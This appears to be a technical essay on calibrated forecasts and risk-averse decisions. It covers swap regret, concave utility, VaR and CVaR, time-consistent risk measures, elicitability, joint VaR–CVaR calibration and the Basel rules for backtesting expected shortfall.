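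The plant operator has no swap regret in any of the three realities above. Halting on all 1,200 days when the operator proceeded would have lost 6,000 instead of 2,400, and proceeding on all 300 days when the operator halted would have lost 6,000 instead of 1,500. Halting on only the "4%" days is not a swap, because a swap must replace an action on every day the operator took it.

A user's swap regret is small if, for each action, the forecasts are nearly right on average over the days on which the user takes that action. This is decision calibration applied to a sequence. But a public forecaster doesn't know which forecasts lead each user to which action. When a forecast consists of two numbers, the forecasts that lead to a given action form a polygon. Rivkin and colleagues divide the polygons into triangles and design a forecaster whose errors nearly cancel within every possible triangle,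 which keeps every user's swap regret small.

Forecasters can also aim for low ordinary regret for every user, which researchers call U-calibration. The table gives the best known rates for users whose losses lie between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| What the forecaster guarantees every user | Total extra loss over T days |
|---|---|
| Low regret, with K possible outcomes | √(KT) |
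| Low swap regret for a yes/no event | √T |
| Low swap regret with k actions, when a forecast is two numbers | √(kT) |
| Low swap regret with k actions, when a forecast is d numbers | d√(kT) |

The last guarantee requires the forecaster to know the largest number of actions any user has and to do much more computation, and it weakens if losses respond very strongly to the outcome. All four totals grow more slowly than T, so the extra loss per day shrinks towards zero. Someone who knows their own losses and learns from experience can achieve a swap regret of about √(kT), so relying on a public forecaster need not add much swap regret.

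Aiming for full calibration instead gives weaker guarantees. Even for a yes/no event, no forecaster can guarantee that total calibration error over T days grows more slowly than about T^0.54. With ten outcomes, the bound for Foster and Vohra's classic method grows as T^(10/11). If we ignore constants, that is about 4,300 after 10,000 days, compared with 100 for √T.

Some users can have regret much lower than √T. If the loss from trusting a forecast changes smoothly with the forecast, as squared error does, announcing the past frequency keeps regret to about log T. Earlier U-calibration methods did not achieve this because they added too much randomness at the start. On most of the first √T days, one such method has at least a 12% chance of forecasting 100%, even if the event never happens. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents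 a way of adding noise to the forecasts that achieves log T for smooth losses and still about √T for all others. The plant operator's loss jumps at the 5% threshold, so only the √T guarantee applies.

Some users also have limits, such as a budget. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, design forecasts for users who choose the best action that appears to meet their limits. These users have low regret even against a benchmark that changes from time to time, and their total overshoot of each limit is small. But only the total is bounded, so slack on some days can offset a large breach on another.

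### Loss must be linear in the forecast

The worst-case result and the guarantees of low swap regret both assume that losses are linear in the forecast, apart from a possible constant. Under this assumption, if a group of forecasts is right on average, the losses calculated from them are too. Kiyani and colleagues state the assumption and describe their decision makers as risk-neutral. Bechavod and colleagues assume the same of both losses and limits, and note that the assumption holds for anyone who minimises expected loss, because an expected loss is linear in the probabilities.

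Sometimes forecasting more quantities restores linearity. Preciado considers a controller that steers towards a target and is penalized by the squared distance by which it misses. Its expected loss depends on both the average disturbance and the average squared disturbance, so a forecast of the average disturbance alone is not enough. But the expected loss is linear in the two averages together. Kiyani and colleagues warn that other losses may require forecasting too many quantities to be practical.

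A decision-calibration check designed for expected loss can miss the risk that a risk-averse decision maker cares about. Preciado notes that certificates for the expected value of a controller's plans do not rank those plans by their risk of breaking a constraint. At the plant, an operator who minimises VaR at 5% proceeds on "1%" and "4%" days and halts on "20%" days, just like the risk-neutral operator, so the same two checks apply. If all 24 failures fall on the "4%" days, both checks pass, but the plant fails on 6% of those days, so the VaR of proceeding is 100 instead of the 0 the operator calculated from the forecast.

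## Which kinds of risk aversion break the argument?

Only one of the three kinds of risk aversion breaks the argument for trusting a fully calibrated forecast. People with a concave utility can still act as if the forecast were true, and so can people who apply VaR or CVaR to each forecast separately. Someone who cares about the worst losses over all cases together cannot, because their best action after one forecast can depend on what might happen after the others, even if every forecast is exactly right.

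### Concave utility

Suppose the plant operator has a wealth of 110 and values wealth by its logarithm. The penalty for losing L is then

φ(L) = log 110 − log(110 − L).

The penalty is 0 for no loss, 0.0465 for a loss of 5 and 2.398 for a loss of 100. The large loss is 20 times the small one, but its penalty is about 52 times as large. If the chance of failure is p, proceeding has an expected penalty of 2.398p, so the operator halts when p exceeds 0.0465/2.398, or 1.94%. When the chance of failure is 2%, this operator halts, while a risk-neutral one proceeds.

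This operator is right to trust the forecast. The proof for risk-neutral people works for any loss function, and φ(L) is a loss function. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of φ, so the result also holds for people who enjoy risk.

Risk aversion does change what a forecast is worth. The forecasts of 2% and 20% save the risk-neutral operator 2.4 a day but are worth nothing to the operator with logarithmic utility, who halts every day with or without them.

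It also changes which weaker guarantees are enough. Full calibration protects this operator, but decision-calibration checks designed for the risk-neutral operator may not, because a threshold of 1.94% puts this operator in much the same position as the earlier one with a threshold of 2%.

So far, every day has started with a wealth of 110. If losses accumulate and the operator applies the logarithm to current wealth, the threshold for halting changes with wealth, from 3.73% at 210 to 4.76% at 1,010. The penalty then depends on wealth as well as the action and the outcome, so the operator needs forecasts calibrated at each level of wealth. If the plant tends to fail more often after a bad month, a forecast calibrated over the whole year may be too low when the operator can least afford a loss.

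An exponential penalty, φ(L) = e^(γL) with γ above 0, keeps the threshold fixed, because past losses multiply every penalty by the same factor. With γ = 0.01, the operator halts above 2.98% at any wealth. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show how exponential utility leads to the entropic risk measure. Written in losses, it is

(1/γ) × log E[e^(γL)].

The logarithm turns the expected penalty back into units of loss.

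### VaR or CVaR applied to each forecast

The argument for trusting the forecast is even shorter for an operator who minimises the VaR or CVaR of each day's loss, even though this operator is not minimising an average. It applies to any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses.

1. Full calibration means that when the forecast is q, outcomes follow q. The losses from each action therefore have exactly the distribution that the operator calculates from q, and the calculated risk is the actual risk in that group of cases.
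2. The action with the smallest calculated risk therefore has the smallest actual risk in the group.

The proof for expected loss then required averaging over the groups. This operator does not need that step, because the aim is to do well after each forecast, not over all cases together.

Choosing between two actions by coin toss would not help an operator who minimises CVaR, because the CVaR of the mixture is never below the smaller of the two actions' CVaRs.

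An operator who minimises CVaR needs the whole distribution, not just a calibrated mean. Suppose a forecaster announces only the expected loss from running a plant, which is 2 on each of two equally common kinds of day. On one kind there is a 2% chance of losing 100, and on the other a 20% chance of losing 10. If halting costs 15, a risk-neutral operator proceeds on both and needs no more information. An operator who minimises CVaR at 5% should halt on the first kind, where the CVaR of proceeding is 40, and proceed on the second, where it is 10. But this operator can't tell the two kinds apart from the announced mean, or work out from it the CVaR of the two taken together, which is 28.

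Gneiting and Resin study what happens when a user sees only one property of the forecast, such as its mean or its variance. They call a forecast calibrated for that property if, among all cases with the same announced value, the outcomes have that value. They prove that full calibration guarantees this for means, for quantiles such as VaR and for the probability of exceeding a threshold. This holds because each of these properties is the point at which an average error changes sign, and an average error that has the same sign in every group keeps that sign when the groups are merged. For example, if the loss exceeds 8 with probability 5% under each of several forecasts, it exceeds 8 in 5% of the merged cases.

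A variance forecast, by contrast, can mislead even when the forecaster is perfect. In an example from Gneiting and Resin, each day's outcome is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that also varies from day to day with variance 1. A perfect forecaster announces the correct distribution every day, so the announced variance is always 1. But the outcomes across all days have variance 2, because the means differ. This misleads someone who sees only the variance, but not someone who sees the whole distribution and so knows the mean. A CVaR announced by itself raises a similar problem.

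It is also not enough for losses to exceed the announced VaR 5% of the time overall. Suppose that, in the same example, the forecaster announces an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted by 1.5, up or down at random. Gneiting and Resin show that the quantiles of such a forecast are right on average but not for each announced value. If the outcomes are losses, they exceed the announced VaR on about 9% of the days when the forecast is centred on −1.5, and on about 1% of the days when it is centred on 1.5. An operator who relies on the VaR each morning takes too much risk on the first group of days and too little on the second.

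### A tail objective over all cases

Now suppose someone wants a small CVaR at 10% over all cases together. They receive one of two equally common, fully calibrated forecasts, A and B. Under B, they have a 4% chance of losing 100 whatever they do. Under A, they choose between a certain loss of 15 and a gamble with a 4% chance of losing 50.

| Choice under A | CVaR given A | CVaR over all cases | Expected loss over all cases |
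|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 15 | 15 | 32 | 9.5 |
| 4% chance of losing 50 | 20 | 30 | 3 |

On A alone, the certain loss has a smaller CVaR than the gamble, but it makes the overall CVaR larger. In 1,000 cases, 500 with each forecast, the worst 10% are 100 cases. Twenty of these are B cases that lose 100. With the certain loss, the other 80 lose 15 each, so the average is (20 × 100 + 80 × 15)/100 = 32. With the gamble, 20 of the other 80 lose 50 and 60 lose nothing, so the average is (20 × 100 + 20 × 50)/100 = 30.

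Someone who looks at A alone averages over the worst 10% of its cases. In the overall tail, only 20 of the 100 cases come from B, so the other 80 come from A and make up 16% of A's cases. Over the worst 16% of A's cases, the gamble loses 12.5 on average, which is less than 15.

The right choice under A can therefore change when only B changes:

| Chance of losing 100 under B | Overall CVaR, certain loss under A | Overall CVaR, gamble under A |
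|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32 | 30 |
| 10% | 57.5 | 60 |

When B becomes more dangerous, it fills 50 places in the worst 100, and the certain loss becomes the better choice. The switch happens when the chance of losing 100 under B is about 6.7%. A stays the same, so the decision maker could not determine which action to take by improving the forecast for A.

Calibration is still useful to this person. If they know how often each forecast occurs, they can combine the forecasts into the correct distribution of losses for any policy and calculate its overall CVaR. But they can no longer rely on choosing the best action for each forecast separately. With 20 possible forecasts and two actions, a risk-neutral person makes 20 comparisons, while checking every policy would mean evaluating more than a million.

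A decision maker who minimises CVaR can recover most of the shortcut by using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. It writes CVaR as the smallest value, over all reserves t, of t plus 1/α times the expected loss beyond t. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes how to use the formula to choose a policy. For a fixed t, the decision maker minimises the expected value of max(L − t, 0), where L is the loss. This is an ordinary expected penalty, so they can again trust each forecast and respond to it separately. They then look for the t that gives the smallest total.

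In the example where B has a 4% chance of losing 100, two values of t matter:

- With t = 0, the penalty is the loss itself. The gamble has an expected penalty of 2 and the certain loss has 15, so the gamble is better. The total is 0 + 10 × 3 = 30.
- With t = 15, the certain loss has no penalty and the gamble has an expected penalty of 0.04 × 35 = 1.4, so the certain loss is better. The total is 15 + 10 × 1.7 = 32.

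No other t gives a total below 30. The decision maker therefore needs one extra number, t, which is the same for every forecast but depends on all of them. If losses build up over several steps, the decision maker must also track the total loss so far.

Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for a given penalty and updating the penalty to suit that policy. They prove that no round makes the result worse, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In the example, if a search of this kind starts at t = 15, the best policy for that t is to take the certain loss. The VaR over all cases is then 15, so t does not change and the CVaR stays at 32.

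### An attempt to choose forecast by forecast

Another approach is to adjust the CVaR level for each forecast, such as from 10% to 16% for A. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a formula that does this correctly for a fixed policy. In losses, the overall CVaR at level α is

the maximum over w of the sum over q of w(q) × (CVaR at level α × w(q)/P(q), given forecast q).

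Here P(q) is the share of all cases with forecast q, and w(q) is the share of the worst cases with that forecast. The shares w(q) add up to 1, and the number of worst cases with forecast q can't exceed the total number of cases with that forecast. With the certain loss under A, w is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The adjusted levels are 16% and 4%, and the formula gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 32.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed also using the formula to find the best policy. Their method picks the best action for each forecast separately at every possible w, and then takes the largest total. Many later algorithms for risk-averse planning adopted it. Hau and colleagues proved that this method can fail to find the best policy, no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

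If we change the example slightly so that the 96% of cases under B that used to lose nothing now lose 7, the overall CVaR is 32 with the certain loss under A and 34.2 with the gamble. A accounts for 80 of the worst 100 cases with the certain loss and 20 with the gamble. The method instead assumes about 67, the number at which A's two actions look equally bad, and so calculates a CVaR of 30.9, which neither action achieves.

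Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failures to this kind of mismatch between the risk levels the method assumes and those the chosen policy produces. They also give a decision problem in which no single policy is best for every starting risk level, even if the policy can respond to a running risk level. They recommend finding a separate policy for each level of risk aversion, as the method with the reserve t does.

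### Measures of risk that agree across stages

Receiving a forecast and then seeing the outcome are two stages. It would be convenient if a decision maker could summarise the risk that remains after each forecast in one figure, and then combine the figures to get the risk over all cases. Expected loss allows this, and so does the entropic measure. CVaR does not, as the following table shows for the original example with the gamble under A:

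| Measure of risk | Given A | Given B | Over all cases | Calculated from the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.01 | 2.56 | 6.65 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| CVaR at 10% | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The last column is the same measure applied again, with the figures given A and given B treated as two equally likely losses. With CVaR, the worst 10% of those losses are all 40.

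Researchers call a measure time consistent if the last two columns always agree. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) gives an equivalent condition. If two risks will look equally bad tomorrow whatever happens, they must look equally bad today. CVaR violates this condition. Given A, a certain loss of 20 has the same CVaR as the gamble, but over all cases the CVaR is 36 with the certain loss and 30 with the gamble.

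Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved how few measures of risk avoid this problem. They consider an endless series of stages with new randomness at each one, and a rule c that assigns to every bounded random loss the certain loss that is equally bad. Written in losses, their conditions are:

- The rule assigns to a certain loss its own value.
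- If one loss is never larger than another and has a positive probability of being smaller, the rule assigns it a smaller value.
- A small change in every possible loss changes c only slightly.
- The value depends only on the final distribution of losses, a property called law invariance.
- The rule is time consistent. At each stage there is an equivalent certain loss that depends only on what can still happen, and putting it in place of the remaining risk leaves c unchanged.
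- For any stake, a bet to win or lose that amount is worse than no bet if the chance of winning is low enough, though still above zero.

A rule meets all these conditions if and only if

c(L) = φ⁻¹(E[φ(L)])

for some continuous, strictly increasing penalty φ. In other words, the only such rules belong to people who minimise an expected penalty. If the rule also rates every uncertain loss as worse than its average, φ grows faster and faster with the loss, so the person has a concave utility.

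Kupper and Schachermayer connect the result to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that a choice between two risks stay the same when both are mixed with a third risk in the same proportion. The two-forecast example violates the axiom because B is the third risk, and changing B reverses the choice under A. Someone with the squared penalty, however, chooses the gamble under A whatever happens under B, because the gamble has an expected penalty of 100 and the certain loss has a penalty of 225.

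A second theorem in the same paper concerns measures that rise by 10 when a known loss of 10 is added to every outcome. VaR and CVaR both have this property. If such a measure is also law invariant, time consistent and affected by every possible loss, it must be entropic, with expected loss and the worst possible loss as special cases. This rules out CVaR at any level between 0 and 100%. The theorem does not rule out VaR, because a loss with a 2% chance does not affect VaR at 5%, but Kupper and Schachermayer cite explicit examples by others in which VaR is also time inconsistent.

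### The timing of information

The theorem depends on law invariance, the condition that only the final distribution matters. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) argue that this is a strong requirement when information arrives in stages. They compare two losses with the same distribution, one that people learn at the first stage and one that stays uncertain until the second. A law-invariant risk measure must treat the two alike.

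They propose a weaker condition, under which the measure may also depend on when the uncertainty is resolved. They prove that, apart from a technical continuity condition, the time-consistent measures of this kind are exactly those built backwards, one stage at a time. At the last stage, one applies an ordinary law-invariant measure to the losses that are still possible. At each earlier stage, one applies such a measure to the figures from the stage after it. Nested CVaR, the CVaR of the CVaRs, is one of these measures. The last column of the table above shows its value for the two-forecast example.

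A fully calibrated forecast is enough for someone who minimises nested CVaR. They can choose the action with the smallest CVaR after each forecast, just as the operator who applies CVaR to each forecast does, because lowering any of these CVaRs cannot raise the nested CVaR.

But nested CVaR no longer always equals the average loss in the worst 10% of all cases. With the gamble under A, nested CVaR is 40, while that average is 30. Without a forecast before the outcome, the same distribution of losses would have a nested CVaR of 30. Nested CVaR can also be too low. Suppose A brings a certain loss of 40 and B still brings a 4% chance of losing 100. The CVaR is 40 after either forecast, so the nested CVaR is also 40. But the worst 10% of all cases consist of the 2% that lose 100 and another 8% that lose 40, with an average loss of 52.

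As that example shows, an organisation could keep CVaR at or below 40 after every forecast and still exceed 40 overall. Acciaio and Penner list several weaker kinds of consistency, and one of the weakest requires only that a risk which will be acceptable tomorrow, whatever happens, is acceptable today. CVaR fails even this test, but a limit on VaR passes it, because if losses exceed the limit with probability at most 10% after every forecast, they do so with probability at most 10% overall.

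Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that only the entropic family of risk measures is both law invariant and time consistent, but their proof used an infinite series of stages. Beiglböck and colleagues showed that two stages are enough, and a forecast followed by an outcome has two stages. Anyone who wants to limit the tail of losses over all cases must therefore either accept that the best choice for each forecast may not be the best policy, or replace the overall tail with a nested figure that measures something else.

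### Learning from a sequence of outcomes

A similar difficulty arises in learning from experience. A learner who cares only about average loss can do nearly as well over time as the best of several fixed options, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman (2006), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, proved that no learner can guarantee this when performance is judged by either of two common measures that balance risk and return.

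One of these is the mean–variance criterion, which in their version adds the standard deviation of losses to the average loss. The proof uses two options and a learner who can divide each period's stake between them. The original is in rewards, but subtracting each reward from 2 gives an equivalent problem in losses. Option 1 loses 0 or 2 with equal probability in each of the first n periods, and then 1 in each of the next n. Option 2 always loses 1.75. The table shows the average loss plus the standard deviation when the zeros and twos are equally frequent:

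| Strategy | After n periods | After 2n periods |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 throughout | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.71 = 1.71 |
| Option 2 throughout | 1.75 + 0 = 1.75 | 1.75 + 0 = 1.75 |
| Option 2, then option 1 | 1.75 + 0 = 1.75 | 1.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 |

Option 2 is better after n periods and option 1 is better after 2n. A learner who starts with option 2 and then switches reduces the average loss to 1.375, but the switch adds 0.375 to the standard deviation, which cancels the gain. Even-Dar and colleagues describe this as a switching cost. Someone who cares only about average loss can switch at any time and immediately get the same results as the new option, but under a risk penalty, the difference between losses before and after the switch also counts against the learner.

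The learner could put a small part of the stake on option 1 from the start. If the split is fixed during the first half, the best compromise still leaves a regret of about 0.011 at both checks, and this regret does not shrink as n grows. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, for any positive weight on the standard deviation, every learner has some constant regret, even one who knows how the losses arise.

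The proof requires the learner to do well at both dates. A learner judged only after 2n periods could put 10% on option 1 in the first half and 100% in the second, scoring 1.68, which is better than either fixed option. But Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao also found, in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, that total mean–variance regret in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of periods T, compared with √T for a risk-neutral learner. For a given distribution of rewards, they found much slower, logarithmic growth, so learning can still work well in favourable conditions.

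The other criterion is the Sharpe ratio, the average gain divided by its standard deviation. Even-Dar and colleagues give a sequence with three equal segments, in which one option gains 0.05, 0.01 and 0.05 per period and the other gains 0.011, 0.009 and 0.05. The second option has the better ratio after two segments (10), and the first has the better ratio after three (about 1.94). No strategy, even one with perfect foresight, can reach more than 71% of the better option's ratio at both dates.

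A public forecaster can guarantee low regret to risk-neutral users, but none can guarantee vanishing regret on every sequence to users who apply a mean–variance criterion to the whole sequence. If one could, trusting its predictions would be a learning method that Even-Dar and colleagues proved cannot exist.

Vanishing regret becomes possible again if risk is measured only over recent periods. Even-Dar and colleagues replace the overall standard deviation with a penalty for departing from the average of the last few periods, and show that a standard learning method with adjusted rewards then has vanishing regret. The window must be short compared with √T, so that the penalty for an earlier choice soon disappears. But in their test on 469 large American stocks over about six years, an equal split across all the stocks outperformed both the adjusted method and the standard ones when these used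 the usual positive learning rates.

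## Can a forecast of tail risk itself be calibrated?

An operator who minimises the CVaR of each day's loss uses only one figure from the forecast distribution, so a forecaster could announce just that figure. Announcing a single figure works for the mean and for VaR, but a forecaster who announces the exact CVaR every day can still be miscalibrated unless they also announce the VaR.

### Elicitable and identifiable properties

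A property is any figure that one can calculate from a distribution, such as its mean, its variance or its CVaR. Statisticians call a property elicitable if some score S(t, y) exists for which

the correct value is the only t that minimises E[S(t, Y)], whatever the distribution of Y.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that means and quantiles are elicitable. For the mean, the score is the squared error, (t − y)². For VaR at level α, where the outcome is a loss L, it is

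α × t + max(L − t, 0).

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula multiplied by α, so the best t is again the VaR. (If several values of t are equally good, the quantile is not unique, and statisticians usually exclude such distributions.)

Elicitability is useful because a forecaster can train a model by minimising the score on past data, and a user can rank forecasters by their average scores.

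A property is identifiable if some error function averages zero exactly when the announced value t is correct. For the mean, this function is t − y, where y is the outcome. For the VaR of a continuous loss, it is 1 − α when the loss exceeds t and −α otherwise, so it averages zero when a share α of losses exceed t. An error function is often the slope of a score, because the average score has zero slope at its minimum.

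### The mixing test

A calibration check pools all the cases with the same forecast value. Accurate forecasts can pass only if pooling preserves that value, which means that if two distributions have the same value of the property being forecast, every mixture of them must have it too.

Every elicitable property passes this test. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, give the short proof, which goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 thesis:

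1. Suppose t is the correct value for two distributions. It then has a smaller expected score than any other value under each of them.
2. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts.
3. So t also has the smallest expected score under the mixture, and is its correct value.

CVaR fails the test. The table shows a certain loss of 15, a gamble with a 3% chance of losing 50, and an equal mixture of the two:

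| | Loses 50 | Loses 15 | Loses 0 | VaR at 10% | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15 | 15 |
| Gamble | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0 | 15 |
| Equal mixture | 1.5% | 50% | 48.5% | 15 | 20.25 |

Suppose 500 days bring the certain loss and 500 bring the gamble. A forecaster who knows which is which correctly announces a CVaR of 15 on all 1,000 days. The worst 100 days consist of 15 that lose 50 and 85 that lose 15, so their average loss is (15 × 50 + 85 × 15)/100 = 20.25. Because this differs from the forecast of 15, the forecasts are miscalibrated even though each day's forecast was correct.

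Exact CVaR forecasts can look too low in the record, but never too high. CVaR is the lowest expected cost that any reserve t can achieve. Using one reserve for a whole mixture cannot give a lower expected cost than choosing the best reserve for each part, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the average of the CVaRs of its parts.

The forecaster could lower the calibration error by making the forecasts less accurate. Announcing 15.01 on the days with the gamble would separate the two kinds of day and reduce the error from 5.25 to at most 0.01. Announcing 20.25 every day would eliminate the error, although 20.25 is too high for both kinds of day.

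A stricter standard, multicalibration, rules out such tricks by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within chosen groups of cases as well as overall. But for CVaR, this can be impossible. If the groups are the two kinds of day, the forecaster must announce 15 in each, which makes the forecasts miscalibrated overall.

### Which measures of risk pass

Noarov and Roth prove that exact forecasts of a property are calibrated in every data set if and only if the property is elicitable. Their theorem has some technical conditions:

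- The property changes continuously with the distribution, and small changes to a distribution can both raise and lower it.
- The outcomes have bounded probability densities.
- The data sets include all those with just two kinds of case.

The negative half of the theorem requires only the last condition and that distributions can be mixed. If a property fails the mixing test, one can always build a data set like the one above, where the exact forecast is the same for two kinds of day but wrong for the pooled days.

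This result rules out most of a large family called distortion risk measures. For losses that are never negative, these have the form

the integral over x from 0 upwards of h(P(L > x)),

where the function h rises from 0 to 1 and changes the weight given to each part of the distribution. If h(p) = p, the measure is the mean. If h jumps from 0 to 1 at α, it is the VaR. For CVaR, h(p) is p/α up to a maximum of 1. With the gamble above, P(L > x) is 3% for every x below 50, so h is 0.3 and the CVaR is 0.3 × 50 = 15.

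Drawing on others' earlier work, Noarov and Roth show that means and quantiles are essentially the only distortion risk measures that can be calibrated. The exceptions are two variants of quantiles, one of which is a weighted average of the smallest and largest possible losses. Weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels cannot be calibrated, apart from special cases such as the mean.

The entropic measure from the previous section, which is not a distortion risk measure, passes the mixing test because it depends only on the average of e^(γL). If two distributions share that average, their mixture has it too. The same argument applies to the certain loss that someone with a concave utility would find as bad as a risky action.

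### Announcing VaR and CVaR together

In the example, the certain loss and the gamble have the same CVaR but different VaRs. A forecaster who announces both VaR and CVaR gives the pair (15, 15) on days with the certain loss and (0, 15) on days with the gamble, so nobody pools the two kinds of day when checking calibration.

Pooling distributions that have the same VaR and the same CVaR changes neither figure. If two distributions have the same VaR, v, the CVaR of each is the average of v + max(L − v, 0)/α. Since v is fixed, this is an ordinary mean, and means pass the mixing test. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls CVaR "conditionally elicitable" for this reason.

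Noarov and Roth use this fact to calibrate the two figures jointly. Their algorithm rounds both to a grid of m values and then repeats two steps, within each group of cases that the user cares about:

1. Correct the VaRs. Among cases with the same announced pair, check how often the loss exceeds the announced VaR. If the share is too far from α, move the VaR to the grid value that brings it closest.
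2. Correct the CVaRs. Among cases with the same announced pair, calculate the average of v + max(L − v, 0)/α, where v is the announced VaR. If the announced CVaR is too far from this average, move it to the nearest grid value.

Changing the CVaRs also changes which cases share a pair, so the VaRs may need correcting again. The process ends because each correction to a VaR lowers the average VaR score by at least some minimum amount. The total number of corrections is at most proportional to m⁴.

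Suppose the forecaster starts by announcing a VaR of 15 and a CVaR of 20.25 every day, and the groups are the two kinds of day. On days with the gamble, the loss exceeds 0 only 3% of the time, so the correct VaR is 0. The CVaR becomes 15, the average of 0 + L/0.1 on those days. On days with the certain loss, the VaR stays at 15 and the CVaR falls to 15, so the forecasts are now exact for both kinds of day.

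The formal guarantee requires losses to be spread over a range, with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere. The plant's losses of 0, 5 or 100 do not meet this condition. The guarantee also weakens as the tail gets smaller, because the bound on the squared error in CVaR contains the factor ((1 − α)/α)², which is 81 at the 10% level and 1,521 at the 2.5% level. Keeping the same bound could therefore take a grid about 19 times as fine.

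A jointly calibrated pair is enough for the plant operator who minimises CVaR after each forecast. Halting always loses 5, so the operator only needs to know whether the CVaR of proceeding is above 5. Among days with the same announced pair, the announced CVaR is correct, and no other policy based only on the pair does better on those days. If both actions were risky, the operator would need each action's figures to be correct among days that share the same figures for both actions.

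The pair is less versatile than a calibrated distribution because it describes only one operator's losses. If a second operator loses 300 when the plant fails and less when it runs badly, the forecaster has to produce separate figures for that operator.

Researchers have since found faster methods for forecasters who must handle any sequence of outcomes. Noarov and Roth's method for this setting checks every group at every step, which is slow when there are many groups. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, instead use a standard learning algorithm to look for patterns in the errors. The table compares how the total squared calibration error for VaR grows over T days, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

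| Method | Growth of total squared error | After a million days |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier efficient method for quantiles | T^(3/4) | 31,623 |
| Noarov and Roth | √T | 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | T^(1/3) | 100 |

The new method works for any single elicitable property that meets a smoothness condition. That includes VaR but not CVaR by itself.

### How regulators check banks' forecasts

Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and large banks may use their own models to calculate how much. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, used to base this calculation on VaR. After the financial crisis, the Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed switching to CVaR, which regulators call expected shortfall.

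The Basel Committee's second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall (here called VaR at the 1% level and CVaR at the 2.5% level). It did so mainly because VaR does not capture "tail risk". The Committee expected the new measure to cover a "broadly similar level of risk" and give more stable results. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations.

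The Committee did not make the same change to backtesting, in which supervisors compare a bank's past forecasts with its actual profits and losses. Under the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall at 97.5%, but supervisors backtest the bank-wide model on VaR at 99%. They count the "exceptions", which are days in the past 250 when the loss exceeded the VaR:

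| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, and about an 11% chance of five or more if exceptions are independent from day to day. In the red zone, the supervisor may stop the bank from using its model.

Each trading desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. It must also show that the profits and losses in its risk model track those from the bank's pricing systems. But none of these tests compares the announced expected shortfall with the losses that followed. An exception counts once however large the loss, so a model with accurate VaRs can pass even if its expected shortfall is much too low.

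### The dispute over backtesting expected shortfall

Gneiting's proof that CVaR is not elicitable led some people to doubt that anyone could backtest it. Carver's *Back-testing expected shortfall*, in *Risk* magazine, reported that the switch from VaR to CVaR made backtesting "difficult, or even impossible". Regulators thought it was enough to keep testing VaR, but Carver pointed out that this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the switch.

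Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one. They proposed three tests of expected shortfall and found them more powerful than the Basel VaR test. One of them requires storing no more data than an ordinary VaR backtest.

The reserve formula shows how a test can work. If a bank announces a VaR of V and a CVaR of C each day, the supervisor can calculate the average of

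V + max(L − V, 0)/α − C.

The expected average is zero if both figures are correct and positive if C is too low. A bank cannot hide a low C by announcing a wrong V, because the correct VaR makes the first two terms as small as possible on average. For the gamble above, those terms average 15 with the correct VaR of 0, but 18.5 with a VaR of 5. In later work, Acerbi and Szekely use what they call a ridge mechanism to explain why efficient tests of expected shortfall are possible. They note that people have always tested variance forecasts, even though variance is not elicitable either.

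Another approach is to test VaR at several levels. CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α, so if several of those VaRs are accurate, the CVaR is likely to be roughly right. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops this into an implicit test of CVaR.

Comparing two models does require a score, and CVaR alone has none. But Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and CVaR are jointly elicitable, which means that there is a score for the pair. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such scores. Written in losses, and without a term that does not depend on the forecast, one of them is

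α × V + max(L − V, 0) + e^(−C) × ( V + max(L − V, 0)/α − C − 1 ).

To see why it works, let R be the expected value of V + max(L − V, 0)/α. The expected score is then

α × R + e^(−C) × (R − C − 1).

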